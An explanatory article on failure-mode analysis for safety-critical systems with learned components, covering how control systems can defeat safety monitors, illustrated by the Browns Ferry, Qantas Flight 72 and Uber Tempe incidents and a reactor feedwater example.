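# Learned components in safety-critical software: failure-mode analysis and interactions with safety monitors

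## What are control systems, safety systems, monitors and failure modes?

Safety-critical software can kill people or destroy an installation if it behaves incorrectly. It runs in nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, trains and cars. For most of its history, programmers wrote it line by line to meet a specification, but developers now also put neural networks into these systems, often to interpret camera images. Safety engineers have well-tried methods for working out how a valve or relay can fail, and less settled methods for ordinary code. It is an open question how far either set of methods applies to neural networks, which are not written by hand.

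Most of these installations share a basic layout. Sensors measure the state of the process, a controller compares the measurements with the values the operators want and computes a correction, and actuators (valves, pumps, motors, brakes) carry out the correction. These parts form the control system, the equipment and software that runs a process or vehicle in normal operation. A safety system is separate equipment that detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state. Reactor engineers call it a protection system, and process engineers call it a safety instrumented system.

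A domestic gas boiler, slightly simplified, has the same layout in miniature:

```
Control system:  water sensor A  →  controller        →  burner valve
Safety system:   water sensor B  →  overheat cut-out  →  shut-off valve
```

The controller opens and closes the burner valve to hold the water at, say, 65 °C. If the water passes 95 °C, the cut-out closes a second valve further up the gas pipe, and that valve stays closed until someone presses a reset button.

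A power reactor has the same division. *Section 7.7 Control Systems Not Required for Safety*, an early review plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives as examples of control systems the controls for pressure, temperature, water level, feedwater and the main turbine. The protection system shuts the reactor down when certain measurements pass their limits, and starts the emergency cooling. *Item A-47*, an NRC study of what control failures can do to a plant, states that nobody relies on the control systems for any safety function during or after an accident.

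### Why the controller meets a lower standard

Separating the control system from the safety system saves effort. A controller has to hold many variables steady through start-up, load changes and shutdown, and its owners keep adjusting it, so proving it safe to a very high standard would be expensive and the proof would soon be out of date. A safety system has a narrow job, so engineers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly. If the two are independent, an accident happens only when the controller goes wrong and the safety system fails on the same occasion, so a mediocre controller is tolerable.

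Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses claimed failure rates to distinguish control systems from safety-related systems. Under *Control systems*, HSE's guidance for people who assess safety reports from major-hazard sites, a control system that is not safety-related may claim a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. If a company claims a lower rate to show that its risk is tolerable, the controller becomes a safety-related system, with the design and testing duties that follow. The lowest rate that anyone may claim for a high-integrity protective system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in 114,000 years. Where preventing an accident depends on an operator responding to an alarm, HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system and typically assumes that he or she will fail to take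 the correct action one time in ten.

Control systems can meet a lower standard than safety systems, but they must still be reasonably reliable, because the safety system has to act every time the controller lets the process drift out of bounds. Other things being equal, ten times as many of these events lead to ten times as many accidents. HSE therefore expects designers to consider the failure rates and failure modes of an ordinary control system wherever these could add to the load on the safety system. In the US, the NRC's draft review plan *7.7 Control Systems* (2015) takes a similar approach. It calls for a structured development process for control software, similar to the one for safety software, but lets reviewers tailor their checks to the control software's "lower safety significance".

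### Safety systems and safety monitors

The boiler's cut-out trips when the water gets too hot, whether the cause is a broken controller, a stuck valve or a stopped pump. A plant-wide safety system generally works the same way, responding to the measured state of the plant regardless of what caused it.

A safety monitor is a safety function that watches a particular controller or component and overrides it when its behaviour becomes hazardous. In a car that steers itself within a lane, for example, a monitor could compare each steering command with the car's speed and block any command that would make the car swerve across the road. Process plants have long used a similar device, the interlock, which HSE describes as preventing a control action that might start an accident. A trip, by contrast, acts once the plant has passed a limit.

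In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) list seven other terms for a safety monitor, including "safety kernel", "guardian agent" and "safety bag". They regard simplicity as a key characteristic because a simple monitor is easier to make reliable.

Keeping a monitor simple is harder than it sounds, because a wrong output is not always dangerous. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. A monitor that stopped the car at every such mistake would be a nuisance. To do better, it needs data about the surroundings as well as the component, which can make it less independent. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional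 monitors often assume the vehicle's own perception software represents the surroundings correctly. If that software misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same data will miss the pedestrian too. Designers have several ways to address this problem, with different drawbacks. It hardly arises for a boiler cut-out with its own thermometer.

### Words for things going wrong

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A *fault* is a defect in a component, whether or not it has had any effect yet, such as a hairline crack in the boiler's temperature sensor. A *failure* is the event in which an item loses the ability to do its job, as when the crack opens and the sensor stops giving a reading. The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002*, a study of how digital safety equipment goes wrong, uses *failure* in this sense and calls a fault that nobody has yet recognised a *latent fault*.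 Because this definition of failure implies that the item once worked, some specialists object to saying that software fails at all.

A *failure mode* is an observable way in which a component's output departs from its intended function. For example, a car's brake light may stay dark when the driver brakes, or stay lit when she does not. A blown bulb and a broken wire are separate causes of the same failure mode, because both leave the light dark. Distinguishing modes from causes lets an analyst trace the consequences of a dark brake light without first finding out why it is dark.

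A *triggering condition* is an input or circumstance that makes a component behave wrongly even though nothing in it is broken. For example, a room thermostat in afternoon sun registers the room as warm, so the boiler stays off and the rest of the house stays cold. Ferreira and colleagues give a driving example, in which a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images encounters people in winter clothes. Replacing the camera or adding a second copy of the detector would not help.

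A *demand* is a situation in which a safety system or monitor must act to prevent an accident, such as the boiler water passing 95 °C with the burner still lit. HSE rates safety systems that face a demand no more than once a year by their probability of failure on each demand, and those that face demands more often or work continuously by their failures per hour.

*Coverage* is the fraction of demands that the monitor handles successfully. If the boilers in a town overheat fifty times and their cut-outs stop the burner on forty-nine of those occasions, coverage is 98 per cent. (The similar phrase "diagnostic coverage", common in standards, refers to something else: how far a system's automatic checks reveal its own failures.)

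A *spurious action* is a protective action taken when none was needed, as when a car's emergency braking system stops it on a motorway with nothing ahead. Such an action can itself cause harm, such as a collision from behind. Spurious actions also limit how cautious a designer can make a monitor, since one that braked at every shadow would have perfect coverage but make the car impossible to drive.

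A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent parts from one cause. For example, dirt in the gas supply could jam both the boiler's burner valve and its shut-off valve open, so the shut-off valve would provide no extra protection. Redundant software can easily fail this way because identical copies of a program contain identical faults. The NRC covers common-cause failures from latent design defects in digital equipment in a separate guidance document, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

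### The layout of a failure-mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes the components one at a time, lists the failure modes of each, and traces the effect of each mode on the system. The American military had written the method down as a standard by 1974 and later revised it as the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The "criticality" in the title refers to an extra step in which the analyst also classifies each mode by its impact on the mission and on the safety of people and equipment, according to the Reliability Analysis Center, a US defence information centre.

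Take the boiler's burner valve. It has two stable positions, open and closed, and it should change position when it receives a signal to do so. For a shut-off valve of this kind, the NRC staff list five failure modes. The valve may stay where it is despite the signal, or move without one. It may move too slowly. It may respond to some signals and not to others, or it may flutter without settling in the new position. An FMEA would give each of these modes its own row. Here is a row for the valve that does not close:

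| Component | Mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner valve | Stays open after the signal to close | Dirt on the valve seat; broken return spring | Burner keeps firing and the water overheats | Water temperature goes on rising after the signal | Overheat cut-out closes the separate shut-off valve |

The "Effect" column requires the most analysis, because filling it in means understanding the whole boiler and not just the valve. The measure listed under "Mitigation" works only if the cut-out, its sensor and the shut-off valve all work, so each of them needs its own row.

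Everything in the table depends on the second column, so the method assumes that the analyst can list the failure modes beforehand. This is reasonable for mechanical and electrical parts. A valve with two positions and two commands can fail in a limited number of ways, and engineers have recorded how thousands of similar valves failed in service. The Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) compiled such records into a catalogue of failure modes and their relative frequencies for use in FMEA. The catalogue covered the electronic, mechanical and electromechanical parts on which RAC had collected data. Quanterion's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (2015) is the fourth publication in a series of this kind, and its introduction calls knowledge of part failure trends "necessary" to a successful FMEA.

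If a failure mode is missing from the list, the analyst will not write a row for it, trace its effects or plan a mitigation. The omission will not be visible in the finished table.

### What makes a component learned

A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by a very large number of adjustable values. In the most common kind of training, developers collect example inputs paired with the correct outputs. They run the inputs through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjust the values slightly to reduce the error. They repeat these steps until the outputs are good enough on examples they held back for testing.

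One of the systems that Sharifi and colleagues studied steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway as it taxis. A camera photographs the ground ahead, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from each image, and the rest of the software steers to bring that distance to zero. The aircraft must stay within five metres of the line. A programmer could have tried to write one routine to find the painted line and another to work out its angle and distance, and a reviewer could then have checked each routine against a written requirement. The five-metre requirement applies to the aircraft as a whole, and the network has no intermediate design derived from it for a reviewer to check. The network's source code describes its arithmetic, but its behaviour depends on parameter values learned in training.

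Ferreira and colleagues count the lack of a well-defined specification among the main obstacles to trusting learned components. Developers train a network to recognize pedestrians because no one can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. Without such a specification, no one can say exactly where the network's competence ends. Testing cannot establish this either, because the range of possible images is far too large for developers to check the whole operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The network's confidence score is also a poor guide, since a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

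Developers also retrain learned components often, as conditions shift or new examples come in. When an engineer revises a conventional program, a colleague can review the lines that changed. Retraining can alter every value in the network, so there is no short list of edits to review. The new version may also get some images wrong that the previous version got right, even if it is more accurate on average.

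A learned component may well be part of the control system, where engineers don't rely on it for safety and instead rely on a separate safety system or monitor. They then need to know how to find the interactions through which the controller could defeat the system meant to stop it, and whether a method that starts from a list of failure modes still works when the controller is learned.

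## How can a control system with no safety role defeat the safety system?

A mediocre controller is tolerable only if whatever makes it fail does not also affect the safety system, so the boiler has a separate thermometer and valve for each system. Larger installations rarely separate the two systems so completely. They may share a pipe, a cable or a set of brakes. Even when they share nothing, the controller's behaviour determines how often and in what circumstances the safety system has to act.

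A controller can defeat a safety system, or turn it into a hazard, in six main ways. The table shows how each could arise in the boiler.

| Route | Example in the boiler | Needs a broken part? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | The controller and the cut-out use one thermometer, which sticks at 60 °C | Usually |
| Shared actuator, network, processor or power supply | The controller and the cut-out close the same gas valve, which jams open | Usually |
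| Safety function acts on false data | The cut-out's thermometer reads 100 °C in cold water, so the cut-out stops the boiler on a freezing night and the pipes burst | Usually |
| Demands more frequent than assumed | New controller settings let the water pass 95 °C every month instead of once in ten years | No |
| Demands the designers did not plan for | The controller lights the burner with the pump off, and water boils at the burner while the cut-out's thermometer, further along the pipe, is still cool | No |
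| Safety function switched off or delayed | The installer bypasses the cut-out because it keeps tripping during start-up | No |

### Shared sensors

If the controller and the safety cut-out share a thermometer, a single fault in it can both cause overheating and prevent the cut-out from tripping. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 60 °C and the controller's setpoint is 65 °C. The controller keeps the burner lit and the water overheats, but the cut-out still receives a reading of 60 °C and never trips.

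Suppose that a thermometer sticks at a low reading once in ten years, and that the owner tests the cut-out's thermometer once a year. If the controller and the cut-out share a thermometer, the boiler overheats unprotected about once in ten years. If each has its own, the controller's thermometer still sticks once in ten years, but the chance that the cut-out's is already stuck is only about 5 per cent, so the accident happens about once in 200 years. The next section works through a similar example from reactors, in which steam-generator level sensors serve both the feedwater controller and the protection system.

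A less obvious form of sharing involves sensing lines, the narrow pipes through which many reactor instruments measure pressure or water level. Work on one instrument can disturb others. NRC's *Browns Ferry 3*, a list of inspection findings for a reactor in Alabama, includes an example from September 2000. A pressure disturbance at a water-level instrument with no safety role caused the reactor to shut down automatically. This was a spurious action that happened without any part breaking. The procedure for returning the instrument to service was not detailed enough to keep staff from disturbing the sensing lines. The NRC gave the finding very low significance because every system for dealing with an accident still worked.

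A sensor shared by the control and safety systems can mislead both without breaking. For example, low sun can blind a working camera that a lane-keeping controller shares with its monitor.

### Shared actuators, networks, processors and power supplies

A shared actuator can jam, as the boiler's valve does in the table. It can also receive two different commands at once, so designers must decide in advance which one takes priority. On a shared processor, a control program stuck in a loop can use up the computing time that the safety function needs. A partial drop in voltage that makes both circuits misbehave is often harder to plan for than a complete loss of shared power, which designers can handle by fitting springs that close valves when the current stops.

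Control and safety systems now often share networks. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) notes in its foreword that plant systems become more integrated as digital control spreads. The agency has also sponsored research for its reviewers on communication between safety equipment and other equipment in licensees' newer control rooms, which rely heavily on digital networks.

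On 19 August 2006, Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor, had a network failure, and both of the recirculation pumps that drive water through its core stopped. The reactor was then producing a lot of power for the little water flowing through it. The core can become unstable in this condition, and operators generally may not enter it on purpose. Plant procedures required the operators to shut the reactor down by hand, and they did, from 40 per cent power according to a letter the NRC (2007) sent to Congress.

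NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls* (2007) summarizes the investigation, which began with the two electronic controllers that set the speed of the pumps. Both had stopped responding, so the operators switched the control power off and on, reset the controllers and restarted the drives. A third controller, for the equipment that purifies water on its way back to the reactor, had failed at the same time, even though it was a redundant system. All three were connected to the plant's computer network.

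On a basic network of this type, devices broadcast packets to every other device. Each device has to spend time reading a packet to determine whether the packet is meant for it. If too many packets arrive, a device may respond late or lock up. Site staff tested the pump controllers and confirmed that heavy traffic made them fail. They also found that the existing 10-megabit-per-second network could carry enough traffic to cause this failure.

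Nobody established where the traffic came from. The water-purification controller may have flooded the network as it failed, disabling two working pump controllers. In an earlier case in commercial process control, a memory malfunction had made one device transmit continually until others locked up. Alternatively, the traffic may have come from elsewhere and disabled all three controllers. The manufacturer of the water-purification controller favoured this explanation. The plant's owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting Unit 3, did the same at Unit 2, and developed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach such devices.

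Browns Ferry is an example of the shared-network route, although no safety system stopped working there. Two pumps had separate controllers on the same network, so a single network fault could stop both. The event placed an extra demand on the safety systems, which the NRC said were "unnecessarily challenged". The agency added that the severity of a similar event would depend on what else was connected. If protection equipment had been on the same network and equally sensitive to traffic, the flood of packets that stopped the pumps could have stopped that equipment too.

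### Safety functions that act on false data

A safety function must be powerful enough to override the controller, so it can also cause an accident. Stopping a boiler by closing its gas valve is nearly always safe, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent way to stop. Its protective functions work by moving the control surfaces, and an unnecessary movement can injure people.

This happened on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. *In-flight upset* (2011) presents the findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's three-year investigation. At 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of the three units that measured its motion and the air around it began mixing wrong values into its output. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and false stall and overspeed warnings followed. About two minutes after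 the fault began, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, milder pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

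The important values were for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers lower the nose when the angle passes a limit. The true angle was about 2.3°, but the faulty unit sometimes sent 50.6°, marked as valid data.

The other two units gave correct readings throughout. With three readings, a computer would normally use the middle one, which a single wild value cannot affect. Airbus had a reason not to do this for angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, so in a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with safeguards that the ATSB reconstructed:

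1. If any reading differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If reading 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, the computer stopped using the current readings and kept its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computer took the average of readings 1 and 2 at that instant, without comparing them with the middle reading first.

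This logic could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting jump or a reading that drifted steadily away, but not two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike ended too soon for the computer to reject the unit, and the second was present when the computer took its unchecked sample. The computer accepted the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26°, as the angle of attack.

Other safeguards did not help. The computers normally limited how fast the angle could change in their calculations. This limit did not apply to the unchecked sample but did apply afterwards, so the false value faded slowly instead of disappearing when the spike ended. An angle above 30° would have made the computers switch to a simpler mode without stall protection, but averaging had brought the false reading below that threshold. Two protective functions then responded together, one commanding 4° of nose-down elevator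 and the other 6°, and the computer added the two commands. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not have changed the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks.

Redundant computers gave no protection against this either. Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification. During the first pitch-down, the channels disagreed because they sampled the data at slightly different times, and another computer took over. It used the same logic and commanded the second pitch-down.

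The accident depended on a malfunction in the reference unit, but the flight computers did what their specification required. Airbus had judged it extremely improbable that two units would fail in the same way at once, but had not fully considered repeated spikes from one unit. The manufacturer had not identified the spikes as a failure mode, and the unit's built-in tests could not detect them in the air data. Peer review, a safety assessment, testing and simulation had all missed the gap in the logic.

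The gap was also very hard to find through operating experience. The ATSB knew of three occurrences of the spikes in more than 128 million hours of operation. Only one had led to a pitch-down, in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely. Airbus had limited what the protective functions could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had stayed too high for two seconds, by which time the computer would have rejected a faulty unit. Airbus later redesigned the logic so that, according to the ATSB (2011), bad data from any one unit no longer affects it.

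On Flight 72, the same computers flew the aircraft and protected it from stalling, so it is not a pure example of a controller without a safety role. Of the three incidents, it still shows most clearly how a safety function can itself become the hazard.

### Demands that come too often or in the wrong form

A safety system can work as designed and still let through more accidents than its owners expected. If the boiler's cut-out fails on one demand in a hundred, and the water overheats once in ten years, an accident should happen about once in a thousand years. If someone then adjusts the controller to heat the house faster, and the water passes 95 °C every month, the same cut-out would let through an accident about every eight years. The controller is following its new settings, so it has not failed.

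The true figure could be worse, because HSE's failure-per-demand ratings apply only to systems called on at most once a year, and the cut-out acts every month. Retraining a learned controller can raise the number of demands in the same way. It can also lower the monitor's coverage, as quantified in a later section.

If a plant counts its trips, an increase in demands on the safety system at least shows up in the records, but a demand in an unexpected form is harder to notice beforehand. Designers choose the speed and strength of each safety function based on the situations in which they expect it to act. A controller can turn a manageable situation into one that the safety function is too slow or too weak to handle.

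A test car did this in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an automated driving system. At 9:58 pm it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The driving system used lasers, radar and cameras to detect objects and sort them into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". Developers commonly use learned components for such work, and the NTSB noted the reliance of automated driving on machine learning. The recorded data give the sequence:

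| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Driving system's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
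| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around it no longer possible; emergency recognized, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The system detected the woman with more than five seconds to spare but never classified her as a pedestrian. A car can avoid a bicycle just as well as a pedestrian, but the classification mattered because of how another part of the software predicted movement. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded the object's past positions and predicted its path afresh. It assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would probably travel along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Each change of classification therefore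 erased the evidence that she was walking across the road.

The designers had also given the system no way to assume that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, a situation their training covered. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have expected.

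When the system recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained. Its emergency braking was limited to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), which could build up at no more than 5 m/s³. Reaching full permitted braking would therefore take at least 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Braking within these limits might have been enough for a hazard recognized three seconds away, but the perception and prediction software recognized this ordinary hazard too late for the braking function to handle it.

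### Safety functions switched off or delayed

Uber's braking function did not use the 1.2 seconds, because the system suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision would have needed braking beyond the limits. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The designers had ruled out hard braking when it could only make a crash less severe.

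Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. Airbus had accepted a two-second delay in stall protection near the ground, which gave the computers time to reject bad data. A delay is a reasonable defence against spurious actions if the demand arrives early enough to leave time for it. In Tempe, the delay used up five-sixths of the remaining time. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, having slowed mainly because its planned route included a right turn ahead.

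The Volvo also had its own factory-installed safety system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver did not respond. This system switched off automatically whenever Uber's driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to select between commands if both systems sent one.

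Both reasons involve routes already discussed, namely interference between sensors and two systems commanding one actuator. The companies avoided those interactions by removing the safety function, which left its work to Uber's software and the operator. Uber's software was in some respects worse than Volvo's system at avoiding collisions, since it braked less hard and only when braking could prevent the crash entirely. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

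Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman moved. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably too favorable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have made the crash much less severe, and might have prevented it.

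With that system off and its own braking delayed, Uber depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one.

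The controller was partly responsible for the operator's inattention. The NTSB cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and become worse at noticing its failures when those failures are rare. A more reliable controller fails less often, but the human monitor may catch a smaller fraction of its failures. If so, a designer who assumes that fraction stays the same will overestimate the benefit of improving the controller.

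Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's emergency braking left on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency, which solved the interference that had led it to disable Volvo's system. It also made the software keep an object's tracking history when the classification changed, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and gradually removed the one-second delay.

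The Tempe crash thus involved a demand outside the braking function's limits. Uber had also delayed one safety function with a one-second suppression and, by agreement with Volvo, had switched off another, Volvo's braking. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no defect in the car's brakes, steering or other mechanical equipment that could have contributed.

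## How does a failure-mode analysis find such an interaction?

Investigators of the events at Browns Ferry, on Flight 72 and in Tempe worked backwards from what had happened, whereas a failure-mode analysis works forwards from a component that might fail. It can find an interaction between control and safety on paper, as long as the analyst follows each failure into both systems. The water-level instruments on a reactor's steam generators are a good worked example, because one of them serves both systems.

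In a pressurized water reactor, hot water from the core flows through a bundle of tubes inside a steam generator. The tubes boil a separate body of water, and the steam drives the turbine. The steam condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generator as *feedwater*. A controller adjusts the feedwater flow to keep the steam generator's water level steady. If the level falls too far, the core loses a way to remove heat, which it keeps producing even after shutdown. The protection system therefore *trips* the reactor before the steam generator runs dry, inserting the control rods to stop the chain reaction.

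*Fault tolerant signal validation for feedwater control system*, by Erin, Catullo and colleagues, is a Westinghouse patent that describes how plants of the time arranged this. Three instrument channels measure the level independently, and any two low readings trip the reactor. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. A single faulty channel can neither trip the reactor by itself nor stop the other two from doing so. Channel 1 has a second job, however, because it also supplies the feedwater controller:

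```
Channel 1  →  low-level vote
           →  isolation device  →  feedwater controller  →  feedwater valve
Channel 2  →  low-level vote
Channel 3  →  low-level vote

Any two low-level votes  →  reactor trip
```

Westinghouse deliberately had the controller and the protection system share instruments. Erin (1989), in *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector*, a report written for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, explains that with shared instruments, the two systems' level readings cannot differ. This preserves the margin between normal operation and the trip limit, so spurious trips are less likely. Staff also have fewer instruments to calibrate and maintain. The isolation device keeps electrical faults in the controller from travelling back into the protection channel, but it does not stop a wrong reading from reaching the controller.

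### Following one failure into both systems

Suppose the controller's target level is 50 per cent, the trip limit is 20 per cent, and channel 1 sticks at 80 per cent. The controller receives this false high reading and closes the feedwater valve. Steam keeps leaving, so the true level falls. When it reaches 20 per cent, channels 2 and 3 both read low and the reactor trips, although channel 1 still reads 80 per cent and cannot vote for a trip.

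In an FMEA, this failure and its neighbours look like this:

| Failure | Effect on the controller | Effect on the low-level trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 reads high | Cuts the feedwater, so the level falls | Channel 1 cannot vote | Channels 2 and 3 trip the reactor |
| Channel 1 reads low | Adds feedwater, so the level rises | Channel 1 votes for a trip when none is needed | Steam generator may overfill; the low-level trip gives no protection |
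| Channel 2 reads high | None | Channel 2 cannot vote | No demand, and channels 1 and 3 can still trip the reactor |
| Channel 1 reads high, and channel 2 also fails high | Cuts the feedwater, so the level falls | Only channel 3 can vote | No trip on low level |

The table has two columns for effects, instead of the one used for the boiler valve, and an analyst finds the interaction only by filling in both.

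Two teams could easily miss the interaction. The controller team would write that a high reading makes the level fall and that the protection system then trips the reactor. The protection team would write that a high reading disables one of three channels and that the other two are enough. Each row is correct, but the controller team has assumed that the protection system is fully working, and the protection team has assumed that no trip is needed at the time.

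The analyst adds the last row of the table because the rules for reactor protection systems require the analysis to consider a second failure. An ordinary FMEA would not include this row, because it examines components one at a time.

### Why the rules add a second failure

Reactor protection systems must meet the *single-failure criterion*, which requires a safety system to work after any one random failure inside it. On a casual reading, the shared level channel passes because channel 1 counts as the one failure, and channels 2 and 3 still trip the reactor.

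The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) ruled out this reading in its standard 279. Erin and colleagues explain that the failure of channel 1 counts as the initiating event, not as the one failure the design must tolerate. If that failure can both create the need for protection and disable a channel meant to provide it, the remaining channels must still provide protection "even when degraded by a second random failure". The second failure leaves only channel 3 working, and the design fails the requirement because a trip needs two votes.

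The rule applies the same standard to faults that start inside the protection system as to faults that start elsewhere. If a feedwater pump stopped, the designer would have to show that the trip still worked with one channel out of action. If the analysis did not assume the extra failure, the design would have less redundancy against a low level caused by its own instrument than against one caused by the pump.

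The successor standard, 603, from IEEE (1991), covers the same problem in clause 6.3. A flow chart in its 1995 correction sheet reduces the decision to three questions about any credible event:

1. Does the event cause a system with no safety role to act?
2. Does that action lead to a condition that requires protection?
3. Does the same event, or any of its consequences, also prevent protective action in the channels that provide the main protection against that condition?

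If all three answers are yes, the designer must meet one of the clause's two further requirements. Otherwise, neither applies. If channel 1 reads high, the controller cuts the feedwater, the low level requires a trip, and channel 1 cannot vote for one, so all three answers are yes. If channel 2 reads high, the first answer is no.

The flow chart begins with a credible event, a category that includes more than random failures. The disturbed sensing line that shut down Browns Ferry 3 in 2000 would qualify, even though nothing had broken. But the analyst still has to think of the event, just as an analyst doing an FMEA has to think of the failure modes.

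Both standards remain in force in the US. According to NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, plants with construction permits issued between January 1971 and May 1999 may use either one, and applications since then must meet the 1991 edition of 603. The proposal would add the 2018 edition, which has a new clause on common-cause failures. In an accompanying draft guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), the NRC warns that data links between digital systems can create hazards that are harder to identify because the systems are complex. An analyst can trace channel 1's signal to the feedwater valve by hand, but tracing every message on a shared network takes far more work.

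### An extra trip or a better signal

The older plants met the rule with a second trip, on low feedwater flow. It compares the steam leaving the generator with the feedwater entering it, using two separate pairs of flow instruments. The reactor trips if either pair shows feedwater falling short of steam by a set margin while channel 2 or channel 3 reads low.

In the earlier case where channel 1 reads high and channel 2 has also failed, the controller has cut the feedwater, so the flow instruments show a shortfall. That shortfall and a low reading on channel 3 together trip the reactor, even though channel 3 is the only working level channel. If the second failure is in a flow instrument instead, channels 2 and 3 both work and the ordinary low-level trip is enough.

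The low-flow trip detects an abrupt failure more readily than a slow one, so the most violent failure of a controller is not always the hardest for a safety system to detect. If channel 1 drifts upwards by one percentage point an hour, the controller keeps the indicated level at 50 per cent, so the true level falls by a point an hour. The two flows then differ so little that the shortfall may never reach the set margin. If channel 2 has also failed, neither trip would operate under the logic in the patent. The operators would have more than a day to notice that channel 3 disagreed with the others, so this is much less urgent than a sudden loss of feedwater.

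According to Erin and colleagues, the low-flow trip's only purpose was to satisfy IEEE 279, and it added four flow channels to the protection system. It also did not fix the original weakness, since one bad level channel could still upset the feedwater and force a trip.

Their alternative is to give the controller a better signal. A *median signal selector* takes all three level readings and passes on the middle one. It finds the middle reading by comparing the readings in pairs, and the patent runs through the steps for readings of 30, 40 and 50 per cent. (Three channels on one steam generator would normally agree much more closely.) The table adds three cases in which channels have failed at 100 per cent:

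| Step | All working: 30, 40, 50 | C fails: 30, 40, 100 | A fails: 100, 40, 50 | A and C fail: 100, 40, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = higher of A and B | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| E = higher of B and C | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| F = higher of C and A | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G = lower of D and E | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Output = lower of G and F | **40** | **40** | **50** | **100** |

When C fails, the output does not change. When A fails, the output moves from 40 to 50, which is still a reading from a working channel. With one bad channel, the median always stays within the range of the two good readings, so the failure does not cause the controller to starve the steam generator of water.

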